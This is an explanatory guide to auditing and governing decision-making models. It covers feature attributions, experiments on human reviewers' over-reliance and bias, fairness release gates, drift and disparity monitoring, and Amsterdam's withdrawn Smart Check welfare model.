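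The team should decide before testing what counts as a pass. It might send a notice only if the main reason stays the same in 19 of 20 runs, and otherwise take more samples or group the competing features. It also needs to record its settings. For SHAP, a lender should at least note which version of Shapley values it used and keep the baseline records, the number of samples and the seed. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions, and offer a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

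People can deliberately make explanations hide a discriminatory model, so a regulator or buyer shouldn't accept them in place of results by group.

### Why developers still use attributions

Defenders of these methods reply that an imperfect explanation can still help developers find mistakes. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model.

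In the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad image classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Then they showed some of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The researchers had planted an obvious fault, so the result doesn't show how often attributions reveal subtle ones.

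Attributions can also point to leaked features, which contain information that wouldn't be available when the model makes its decision. Suppose a lender's training data include the number of calls from debt collectors, most of them made after the customer stopped paying. The model would look very accurate in testing, and this feature would probably rank first among the attributions. A developer who noticed this could check the dates of the calls, remove the feature and measure how far accuracy fell.

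Attributions are useful here because the developer can check a suspicion raised by an attribution without trusting the method that produced it. A false alarm takes up an hour or two of work. A list with no suspicious features is much weaker evidence, because the method may have given a harmful feature little or no credit, as it did with ethnicity in the postcode example. Unlike the developer, a refused applicant usually can't rerun the model to check whether the stated reason was true.

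## Whether explanations and human review improve decisions

Even an explanation that describes a model correctly may not help the person who reads it. When a model is wrong about a loan applicant, an accurate explanation gives the model's actual reasons for the score, but the loan officer still has to notice that the score is wrong. Companies often want explanations to make staff trust a model more, which can conflict with their aim of having staff catch its errors.

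### Why more trust is not the goal

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 80 right. A reviewer sees each answer and makes the final decision, following the AI in 76 of the 80 cases where it is right and in 16 of the 20 where it is wrong. The reviewer agrees with the AI 92% of the time, corrects four of its mistakes and adds four new ones, so accuracy stays at 80%. The table compares this reviewer with three others.

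| Reviewer | Follows the AI when it is right | Follows the AI when it is wrong | Agreement | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer above | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 92% | 80% |
| Trusts the AI completely | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Distrusts it in general | 60 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 72% | 68% |
| Spots more of its mistakes | 76 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 84% | 88% |

If an explanation made the first reviewer trust the AI completely, agreement would rise to 100% but accuracy would not change. The most accurate reviewer agrees with the AI less often than the first reviewer. Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. The first reviewer's over-reliance is 80% (16 of 20) and their under-reliance is 5% (4 of 80). A useful explanation would reduce over-reliance without increasing under-reliance by much.

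### What explanations add to accuracy

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 experiments, from 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI), in which people made decisions with a right and a wrong answer. It compares people who had an AI's advice and an explanation with people who had no help, using data from 4,589 participants, and with people who had only the AI's advice, using data from 7,706 participants.

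Haag reports standardised mean differences, which divide the gap in average accuracy between two groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals' accuracy varies. People given AI answers with explanations were more accurate than people without help by 0.52, a moderate effect, but more accurate than people given only the AI's answers by just 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points, these would be gains of about 5 points and 1 point. Most of the benefit therefore came from the AI's answers rather than the explanations.

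Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias from faults such as unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The added effect of explanations was 0.28 in high-risk experiments, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in low-risk ones, where it was not statistically significant. Without the high-risk experiments, the overall effect fell to 0.07, and the interval included zero.

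The type of explanation made no clear difference. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could be due to chance. Haag suggests that the fit between the explanation and the task matters more than the type, though the analysis didn't test this. The analysis also left out experiments in which people saw explanations only after deciding, so it provides little evidence on whether explanations teach people to make better decisions later. It measured only accuracy, so it would not capture other benefits, such as saving a loan officer ten minutes per case.

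### Why trust is a different measure

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. They call this moderate in some places and weak in others, but it is weak by the scale they use. At that level, explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

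This result can't confirm or contradict Haag's, because Haag counted correct decisions, while most of the studies in Atf and Lewis measured trust with questionnaires. An explanation that led the first reviewer in the table above to trust the model completely would count as a success in a trust survey but a failure in an accuracy test. Whether higher trust is desirable also depends on the model, since a good explanation of an unreliable model might reasonably make people trust it less.

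Trust can also come from sources other than explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a Vienna project in which residents used a tool that estimated their carbon footprints. Detailed explanations of the calculation did little to change their views. They trusted the tool mainly because they believed it was made by researchers rather than a profit-seeking company. Atf and Lewis advise designers to focus on making the system trustworthy, which they can control more directly than users' feelings.

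### When people can check the answer

Explanations seem to help most when they make a wrong answer easy to spot. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants, which found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided.

A list of feature attributions often doesn't make a decision easier to check. A loan officer who sees that card debt took 8 points off an applicant's score still has to assess the whole application to judge whether the decision was right. A note that the score relied on a missed payment in March is easier to check, because the officer can open the payment record.

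In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight factual claims each, along with an AI's verdict on each claim. Two source documents were available beside each verdict. The verdicts were wrong half the time, and participants chose whether to use each one or do more research. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw the verdict and a certainty score without an explanation.

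Participants used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference to either figure. Participants reported relying on the documents more than on anything else, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that provided links to outside sources, people opened them only 10% to 28% of the time. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more and the documents less.

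The results suggest that reviewers will use evidence if it is on the same screen. They don't show how much the evidence improved decisions, because every group had it. Some reviewers may have relied on the explanations instead of checking for themselves, since about 56% of people in the two explanation groups opened every document, compared with 83% of those without an explanation.

### When the recommendations are biased

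Companies often rely on human review to catch discrimination as well as ordinary mistakes, and European law partly relies on it too. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 528 people in the United States, who completed 1,526 usable résumé-screening scenarios for 16 occupations.

In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified. Two of them were White, and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian, as names and club memberships indicated. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded scenarios in which participants chose that person. One group therefore always got two of the three places. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. They based the moderate level of bias on tests of three real language models and made the severe level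 as extreme as possible. These are the results for high-status jobs:

| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Always favoured White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favoured other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Always favoured other candidates | 0% | 9% |

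Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose White and non-White candidates at about equal rates. When the AI was moderately biased, they matched it almost exactly, and when it was severely biased, they gave the favoured group more places about 90% of the time. Rating the AI's recommendations as poor did little to reduce their influence. When the AI always favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs, participants who gave it poor ratings were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates than they were without AI.

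Before screening the résumés, some participants took an implicit association test, which measured how quickly they linked racial groups with high or low status. Taking the test first made participants about 13% more likely to select candidates who went against racial stereotypes about a job's status. Some employers use such tests in bias training, and this result is weak support for that training. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect that depended on the job's status, but none of the direct comparisons was significant, and participants' test scores didn't predict their choices.

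The experiment was a simulation with online participants, many of whom had little or no hiring experience, and nobody got or lost a job. All the candidates were men. The four main candidates were also so similar in quality that participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse one. The results show that a recommendation can settle a close decision, but not that recruiters would pass over a clearly stronger candidate to follow the AI.

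Professionals followed AI much less closely in the experiment that Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one person from each of 12 pairs of job or loan applicants, and earned more if a chosen applicant performed well or repaid more. Some participants had no AI, while others had either a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected the AI's grade, and the researchers warned users of the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

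Despite the explanations and the warning, participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. They followed neither closely, choosing an applicant the AI had graded two points higher only about 55% of the time. The advice still affected whom they chose. Participants without AI slightly favoured women, those with the fair model showed no preference, and those with the generic model discriminated against women. Most participants would have earned more by following either model every time.

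The two experiments got different results on how closely people follow AI, perhaps because the professionals were choosing between applicants with visible differences in age, income and education, and had already stated their own preferences. In both, a biased model skewed the final decisions that people made. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the European study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. A company therefore has to measure and reduce a model's disparities before reviewers see its output.

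Follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest another obstacle. They saw their role as representing their employer, and they put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

### What people judged by AI think of it

Review can also come after a decision, when someone appeals. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked whether such review makes AI more acceptable in welfare systems. Across three surveys, 3,249 people in the United States and Britain considered AI systems that decided claims faster than public servants but wrongly rejected more people.

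People in the first American survey would accept an increase of about 2.4 percentage points in wrongful rejections for each week saved, compared with 5 points in the British survey. In both surveys, people receiving benefits leaned more toward a public servant than other people did, answering about 6 points lower on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). In a third survey, in which people chose between pairs of AI systems, recipients gave about half as much weight to speed as non-recipients did, but nearly as much to accuracy.

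Non-recipients also misjudged what recipients wanted. In Britain, they overestimated recipients' willingness to accept AI by 4.2 points, even though the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Recipients' guesses about non-recipients were off by only 0.9 points, which could be chance. Non-recipients who knew a recipient or had claimed other benefits didn't guess measurably better. A company that asks its staff or the general public what refused customers would find acceptable may therefore get the wrong answer.

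Some participants in the British survey were told that claimants could appeal to a public servant. They believed this, but the right of appeal had no statistically significant effect on whether they preferred the AI. The Max Planck Society's press release about the study, *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), says that the right of appeal "slightly increased trust", which is more than the paper's result on preferences supports. An appeal may do little to reassure people who would have to live without the money while they waited for the outcome.

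The surveys measured stated preferences about hypothetical systems. The AI was never more accurate than the public servants, so the surveys can't show how recipients would feel about a system that made fewer mistakes than public servants do. A right of appeal may still be worth having, because it can correct wrong decisions even if it doesn't make people like the system.

### Which review designs have evidence behind them

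**Deciding before seeing the AI's answer** has the best support. It is one of several "cognitive forcing" methods, which interrupt people before they accept an answer automatically. Medicine and aviation used similar methods, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis, before researchers applied them to AI. *AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decisions, withholding the AI's answer or requiring people to commit to their own first reduces over-reliance more dependably than explanations do. Raees and Papangelis also list cognitive forcing among the methods that improved reliance, along with giving people a second opinion.

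Cognitive forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. The methods did worst with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the methods that most reduced over-reliance frustrating or cumbersome. A company could limit the burden by using cognitive forcing only for refusals and borderline scores.

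Some research supports showing reviewers the evidence, mostly in tasks like fact-checking, where a document can show whether an answer is correct. A lender's reviewer should at least be able to open the payment record or payslip behind each important feature without leaving the screen.

**Showing uncertainty** has mixed results. Raees and Papangelis list it as having no effect on appropriate reliance, while Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which it reduced over-reliance. In Warren and colleagues' own experiment, people used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when its certainty was high and 47% when it was low, even though the researchers had chosen claims for which certainty had no connection with whether the AI was right. A company should therefore check that verdicts marked 90% certain are right about 90% of the time before it shows reviewers the number.

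**Planting known errors** means occasionally giving reviewers a case in which the company knows the AI's answer is wrong. This is a good way to measure how careful reviewers are, and experiments on over-reliance do much the same when they deliberately include wrong advice. There is little basis for claiming that it makes reviewers more careful, because it isn't among the interventions that Raees and Papangelis compare.

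Most of this evidence comes from people with no special knowledge of the task. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven simulated the AI. A company should test a design on its own reviewers before adopting it widely.

### How to measure reviewers

A company needs cases with known answers, such as old loans that customers have repaid or defaulted on, or new files that experts have checked thoroughly. It should record each reviewer's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision. Here is how the reviewer from the first example might have reached 80% after deciding alone first:

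| AI's answer | Reviewer's first answer | Cases | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

The reviewer alone was right in 70 cases, so the AI helped. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures of how a reviewer responds to the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance is how often the reviewer switches to the AI's answer when the reviewer starts out wrong and the AI is right, here in 16 of 20 cases, or 80%. Relative self-reliance is how often the reviewer keeps their own answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong, here in 4 of 10 cases, or 40%.

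The table also divides the 16 cases of over-reliance into two kinds. In ten, the reviewer had made the same mistake as the AI and needed better information or training, not just more scepticism. In the other six, the reviewer gave up a right answer after seeing the AI's wrong one. Requiring reviewers to write down a reason before switching might prevent some of these. If reviewers had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's when the two differed, final accuracy would have been 90%.

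With twenty planted errors, a company could estimate an over-reliance rate of 80% only to within about 18 percentage points, so it should pool results across reviewers or collect them over several months. The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones and be rare enough that reviewers don't start to suspect every case. The company must also remove the planted cases before they affect a real applicant.

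A company can test whether the AI is skewing decisions between groups by hiding its recommendation in a random share of cases, as Wilson and colleagues did in one of their scenarios. Suppose recruiters shortlist 40% of 400 women when they can't see the recommendation and 30% of another 400 when they can. The drop is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 7. If the rate for men doesn't change, the recommendation probably disadvantages women.

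Accuracy alone can misrepresent a reviewer's value when some mistakes cost more than others. Suppose a loan officer reviews the example lender's 720 refusals and approves 184 of them, of which 140 would repay and 44 would default. The number of correct decisions rises from 1,560 to 1,656, but the lender gains 140 units on the repaid loans and loses 176 on the defaults, so its profit falls by 36. Only 76% of the officer's reversals were right, below the lender's break-even point of 80%. The lender may still decide that lending to 140 more good payers is worth 36 units, but it needs to know the effect on profit as well as accuracy to make that decision.

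Raees and Papangelis note that few studies track how people's reliance on AI changes over time. A reviewer who checks carefully in the first week may be approving everything by the sixth month. A company should therefore repeat these measurements, especially after it changes the model or increases each reviewer's caseload.

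## Releasing the model and monitoring it in use

A model can pass every test on past records and still treat new applicants badly. To limit the harm, a company can release it in stages. Software first checks the finished model against set limits. The model then scores real cases without affecting anyone, and next runs in a small pilot beside the existing process. If it does well, the company puts it into full use, monitors it, and keeps a rule for when to withdraw it.

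### Automated release checks

Software teams commonly run automated tests on each new version of their code and block its release if a test fails. A release check for a model, often called a gate, does the same for disparities between groups. The team writes its limits into a file, and the software blocks any model that exceeds them. In an illustrative example from *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), the software also opens a repair ticket that names the affected group, and a reviewer can approve the release only after the model passes a new check. The paper makes no empirical claims for this example.

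A gate should also confirm that the model going live is the one the team tested. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, describes systems that calculate a digital fingerprint of the data, settings and model. An undocumented change to any of them produces a different fingerprint. Many of the studies propose designs or prototypes, but few test them over long periods in real use.

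Commercial software doesn't necessarily block a bad model. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) examined commercial tools that build models automatically for human-resources departments. In Dataiku, users often had to set up the fairness limits themselves, and DataRobot produced output without restriction despite an equal-opportunity gap of 82 percentage points.

*Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that blocks a model for predicting heart disease if either of two gaps between men and women exceeds 0.05. The first is the demographic parity difference, the gap in the share of patients predicted to have the disease. The second is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. On the main dataset, reweighting the records cut the first gap from 0.31 to 0.04, while the second rose from 0 to 0.03 and accuracy fell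 from 88% to 86%. The audit took only 41 seconds.

The experiment provides much less evidence about fairness. The main dataset has 303 patients, and the gate used a fifth of them, or about 61. If 20 of those were women, changing the prediction for one woman would move the women's rate by 5 percentage points, which is as much as the limit. The margin of error on the gap between women's and men's rates would be about 27 points.

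The results are also hard to reconcile with each other. If error rates are identical for both sexes, predictions can differ by 31 points only if heart disease was at least 31 points more common in one sex among the patients tested. A model that caught 86% of cases and wrongly flagged 14% of healthy patients in both sexes would then have a gap of at least 22 points, not 4. If one sex is ill more often, closing the gap means missing sick patients or wrongly flagging healthy ones.

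Hossain and colleagues also used a dataset of 70,000 patients, but the models there met both limits without correction, so that dataset didn't test the correction on a larger scale. Their "production" monitoring was a 30-day simulation. In one place they report a demographic parity difference of 0.07 during monitoring, above their own limit, and say that no alert went off.

Even with better data, a gate based only on the measured gap will make mistakes. In simulations for *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, Fan and Wang (2026) found that such a rule raised a false alarm in 37% of the cases that needed no action and missed 16% of those that did. Their alternative also uses the margin of error, the number of relevant people in the smaller group, and the probability that the true gap is large enough to matter. It cut false alarms to about 4% and misses to about 5%. Across 38 audits of standard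 datasets, the simple rule called for correction in 32 and the fuller rule in 8. In another 20, the fuller rule recommended collecting more data first. The fuller rule was too slow to act when serious disparities were very rare, and Fan and Wang haven't tested it on live systems.

Suppose the example lender allows a gap of at most 5 points in true positive rates, and a new model has a measured gap of 8 points. With 2,000 good payers from each group, the margin of error is about 2 points, so the gate should block the model. If the test includes only 100 from each group, the margin is about 10 points, which is too wide to tell whether the true gap exceeds the limit. The lender can then keep the model in a trial that doesn't affect lending decisions until it has enough cases.

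### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam went through most of these stages with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city's records are unusually open, and journalists obtained the code, several versions of the model and its results for each group.

Caseworkers in Amsterdam screen welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted the model to take over the screening so that investigators would look into fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

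Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine with 15 features, including assets, past benefits and the number of addresses on file. It used no protected characteristics, and the developers tried to avoid proxies such as postcode. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56 but didn't automatically reject them. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee checked whether a flagged case deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

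The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The labels recorded whether an application had been worth investigating, which was partly a matter of opinion, so the model could have learned caseworkers' prejudices. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
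|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but harsher on Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. In *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam tells its developers to identify which groups a system could harm and how, then choose a measure to match. The main harm from Smart Check was an investigation without cause, so the city chose the second measure, the false positive share, to spread that burden evenly across groups. It rejected the last measure as too focused on the model's efficiency.

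The false positive share has a weakness, because it divides by everyone in the group instead of only those who could be wrongly flagged. The figures in the table imply that 40% of the non-Dutch applicants and 53% of the Dutch applicants were not worth investigating. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, it would pass the city's test. But a non-Dutch applicant who was not worth investigating would have a 37% chance of being flagged, compared with 28% for a Dutch one.

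### The trial and the live pilot

In the trial without consequences, the city ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which organisations rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the opposite of the model's bias.

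The developers then reweighted the training data. Among applications worth investigating, they gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western ones, and they did the reverse for the other applications. This nearly equalised the two groups' false positive shares. The gap between the groups in the share of flags that were mistaken grew, as one would expect from their unequal base rates. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants also grew. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

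The Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients, got the city to drop age and other variables, but in March 2022 it still called for the project to end. It argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an adviser to the city, warned that balancing nationality overall could leave the model biased against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

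The live pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023, though published accounts differ on the dates. It covered nearly 1,600 applications. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch nationals. The model also led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating.

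The city gives a more favourable account on its research site, openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. A pilot of this size could easily have been inconclusive. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 9% of 800 men and 11% of 800 women, a rate 22% higher for women. The margin of error on that 2-point gap would be about 3 points. The city would have needed about 3,500 people of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

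The pilot's design may also have made the results harder to interpret. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced caseworkers' screening, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications. According to the Pulitzer Center story, however, a human reviewed each application at the same time. A better design is for caseworkers to assess every application without seeing the score, and for investigators to check everything that the caseworkers or the model flag, plus a random sample of the rest. The sample is needed to estimate how many problems both missed.

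Outside checks had limits too. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports designed tests that the city ran itself. The city returned only totals for each characteristic separately, such as sex, age or citizenship, which can't show how the model treated groups like migrant women. The auditors had to trust these figures, though they saw no sign of manipulation. The city couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its new results for the reweighted model differed from its published ones by more than rounding could explain.

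In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project because the city couldn't be sure of preventing discrimination. The council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consulting firm Deloitte. It then went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

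### When the base rate changes

More than half of Smart Check's training cases were worth investigating, but the old process flagged only about 7% of applicants. A model trained on those cases can give scores that are far too high for applicants in general.

The size of the error is easy to calculate under some simplifying assumptions. Suppose the scores were accurate probabilities for a population with a 50% base rate, the true rate among live applicants was 7%, and the two kinds of applicant otherwise looked the same as in training. The odds of a probability p are p ÷ (1 − p), and the correction is:

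true odds = odds from the score × (live base odds ÷ training base odds)

A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 1.27. The live base odds are 0.07 ÷ 0.93, or 0.075, and the training base odds are 1. Multiplying 1.27 by the ratio of live to training base odds gives true odds of 0.096, or a probability of about 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance of being worth investigating, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

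This is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened. The 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, and the true rate could be higher or lower. Past investigations also weren't a random sample of applications. The pilot's success rate was close to the caseworkers', which suggests the actual distortion was smaller. But Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was probably too low, and a trial on a random sample of live applications would have given the city a better threshold.

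A change in base rate can also create a disparity. The model that wrongly flags 15% of all applicants in each group does so by flagging 37% of the non-Dutch and 28% of the Dutch applicants who aren't worth investigating. If 93% of live applicants in each group aren't worth investigating, it will wrongly flag 35% of all non-Dutch applicants and 26% of all Dutch ones. The gap in the pilot was in the opposite direction, so a change in base rate can't explain Smart Check's reversal, and the published records don't establish the cause. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations but might not have removed the bias.

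### Measuring drift

Drift can be sudden. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, hospitals' patients changed so much that a model for detecting sepsis issued 43% more alerts, and staff temporarily switched it off. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) cite this case along with slower declines in the performance of other medical models. Ordinary software monitoring misses such problems because the servers keep running normally.

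One common measure of drift is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which compares the values of a feature in the training data with recent values:

KS = the largest value of |F₀(x) − F₁(x)|

F₀(x) is the share of training records with a value of x or less, and F₁(x) is the same share among recent records. Suppose a lender compares applicants' card debt:

| Card debt up to | Training records | Recent applicants | Difference |
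|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 30% | 22% | 8 points |
| $4,000 | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| $6,000 | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| $10,000 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

At these cut-offs, the KS statistic is 0.15. Hossain and colleagues retrain their model automatically when the statistic exceeds 0.20, but a fixed limit has the same weakness here as in a gate. With only 50 recent records, the statistic reaches about 0.19 by chance one time in 20.

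Automatic retraining can also make a model worse. If a supplier starts sending debts in cents instead of dollars, the statistic will jump, and retraining would teach the model the error when the lender needs to repair the data. Nirujan and colleagues describe a method that maps how parts of a system affect one another and traces a change to its likely source. They note that unexplained alerts contribute to alert fatigue, in which staff stop responding. A company that tests 20 features a day at the usual 5% level can expect one false alarm a day.

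### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Software can detect a change in inputs almost at once. One phishing detector in Nirujan and colleagues' review reportedly found drift within 18 seconds while handling 2,300 requests a second. But if a lender defines default as three missed payments in the first year, it can't fully assess January's loans until the following January. Until then, recent loans will look safer than old ones because their borrowers have had less time to default. The lender should compare loans at the same age, for example by the share that missed a payment in their first three months.

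Monitoring a model's inputs can't replace checking its predictions against outcomes. If employers in one industry start laying people off, loan applicants with the same incomes and debts may become less likely to repay, even though every feature and score looks the same as before. Ferrara points out that there are mathematical limits on how well anyone can estimate accuracy or fairness without outcomes, and that privacy law may prevent a company from collecting the group data it needs.

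Because of the selective labels problem, some outcomes are never observed. The remedy is again to approve or investigate a small random sample of the cases that would otherwise be refused or left uninvestigated.

Such samples also help to break feedback loops, in which a model's decisions shape the data that later models learn from. Suppose 10% of applications in each of two districts contain a serious error. A city investigates 100 applications in the north and 50 in the south, and finds 10 errors in the north and 5 in the south. If it divides the next 150 investigations in proportion to the errors found, it will repeat the same split. The records will seem to support this split every year, although the two districts have the same error rate. If the city instead sends every investigation to the district with more recorded errors, it will never investigate the south again.

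Dividing the errors by the number of investigations corrects this mistake and gives a rate of 10% in both places. The correction is less reliable once a model picks the most suspicious cases, because those cases don't represent the district. The city could reserve 15 of the 150 investigations for applications drawn at random and weight these appropriately in retraining. It should also record whether each case was chosen by the model, by staff or at random. Ferrara cites research showing that these feedback loops can perpetuate unfairness even when a model passed a fairness test at release.

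### Why disparities need their own alarms

Overall figures can hide a change that affects one group. If group B makes up 10% of applicants and group A doesn't change, the overall KS statistic can't rise above 0.10 however much B changes, so an alarm set at 0.20 would never go off.

Davis and colleagues tracked disparities in model accuracy between patient groups over ten years. They trained models on 2013 surgery records from American veterans' hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then tested them every quarter on a total of 1.57 million later operations. The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and White patients, but more so for Black patients. The gap in accuracy between men and women grew in all three models.

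The researchers also updated a second copy of each model whenever its overall calibration got worse. Updating the readmission model returned the gap in accuracy between men and women to near its original size. Updating the pneumonia model improved accuracy for both Black and White patients but didn't close the gap between them. It also improved calibration more for men, who had ten times as many records as women, and left a larger calibration gap in later years than the original model had. The study was exploratory and compared only two races and two sexes, but it shows that a company can't rely on routine updates to keep disparities stable.

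A disparity alarm has to distinguish a lasting change from monthly noise. *KAISEN* (2026), a system for auditing clinical models, uses a running total called a CUSUM:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + current gap − normal gap − allowance)

The alarm goes off when the total reaches a set level. The example lender's normal gap in approval rates is 24 points, and it might choose an allowance of 1 and an alarm level of 6. If the gap rises to 27 points and stays there, the total grows by 2 each month and reaches 6 in the third month. A single month at 29 points adds 4 to the total, which then falls by 1 a month once the gap returns to normal.

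*KAISEN* reports both how long the alarm takes to detect a real change and how often it goes off by mistake, since either figure alone can mislead. With 1,000 applicants from each group every month, the lender's alarm would give a false warning about once in eight years. With only 100 from each group, it would give one every few months, so the lender would have to use longer periods or accept slower detection.

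An alarm that detects changes will miss a large gap that was there from the start. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* instead monitored 21 combinations of model and task against a fixed limit of 0.1. Nine set off the alarm within two steps of release because the attempt to reduce their disparity had never brought it below the limit. Another five set it off seven or eight steps into a simulated shift, and seven never did. In one of those seven, the disparity rose from 0.010 to nearly 0.13 but didn't stay high long enough to set off the alarm. The researchers chose the size of each shift, so these counts show how the alarm behaves, but not how often real models deteriorate. A lender should therefore use a fixed limit alongside an alarm for changes.

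### Deciding when to withdraw a model

An alarm is useful only if someone has the authority and the duty to respond. Nirujan and colleagues found that few studies offer concrete ways to assign this responsibility. According to *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, researchers and policymakers still have to determine whether and when a change in fairness should lead hospitals to pause a tool.

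A company can answer it for its own model before release. The example lender's rule might look like this, with limits that suit its size and the harm at stake:

| What the lender sees | Who responds | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2% of values in a main field are blank or impossible | Data engineer on duty | Stop automatic decisions the same day and repair the field |
| The KS statistic for a main feature exceeds 0.20 | Model developer | Find the cause within two weeks, before any retraining |
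| The disparity alarm goes off | Head of fair lending | Send the affected group's refusals for human review and report within a month |
| The gap in true positive rates, estimated with the help of random approvals, is clearly above the limit | Chief risk officer | Withdraw the model |

The person who can withdraw the model shouldn't be someone whose bonus depends on keeping it running.

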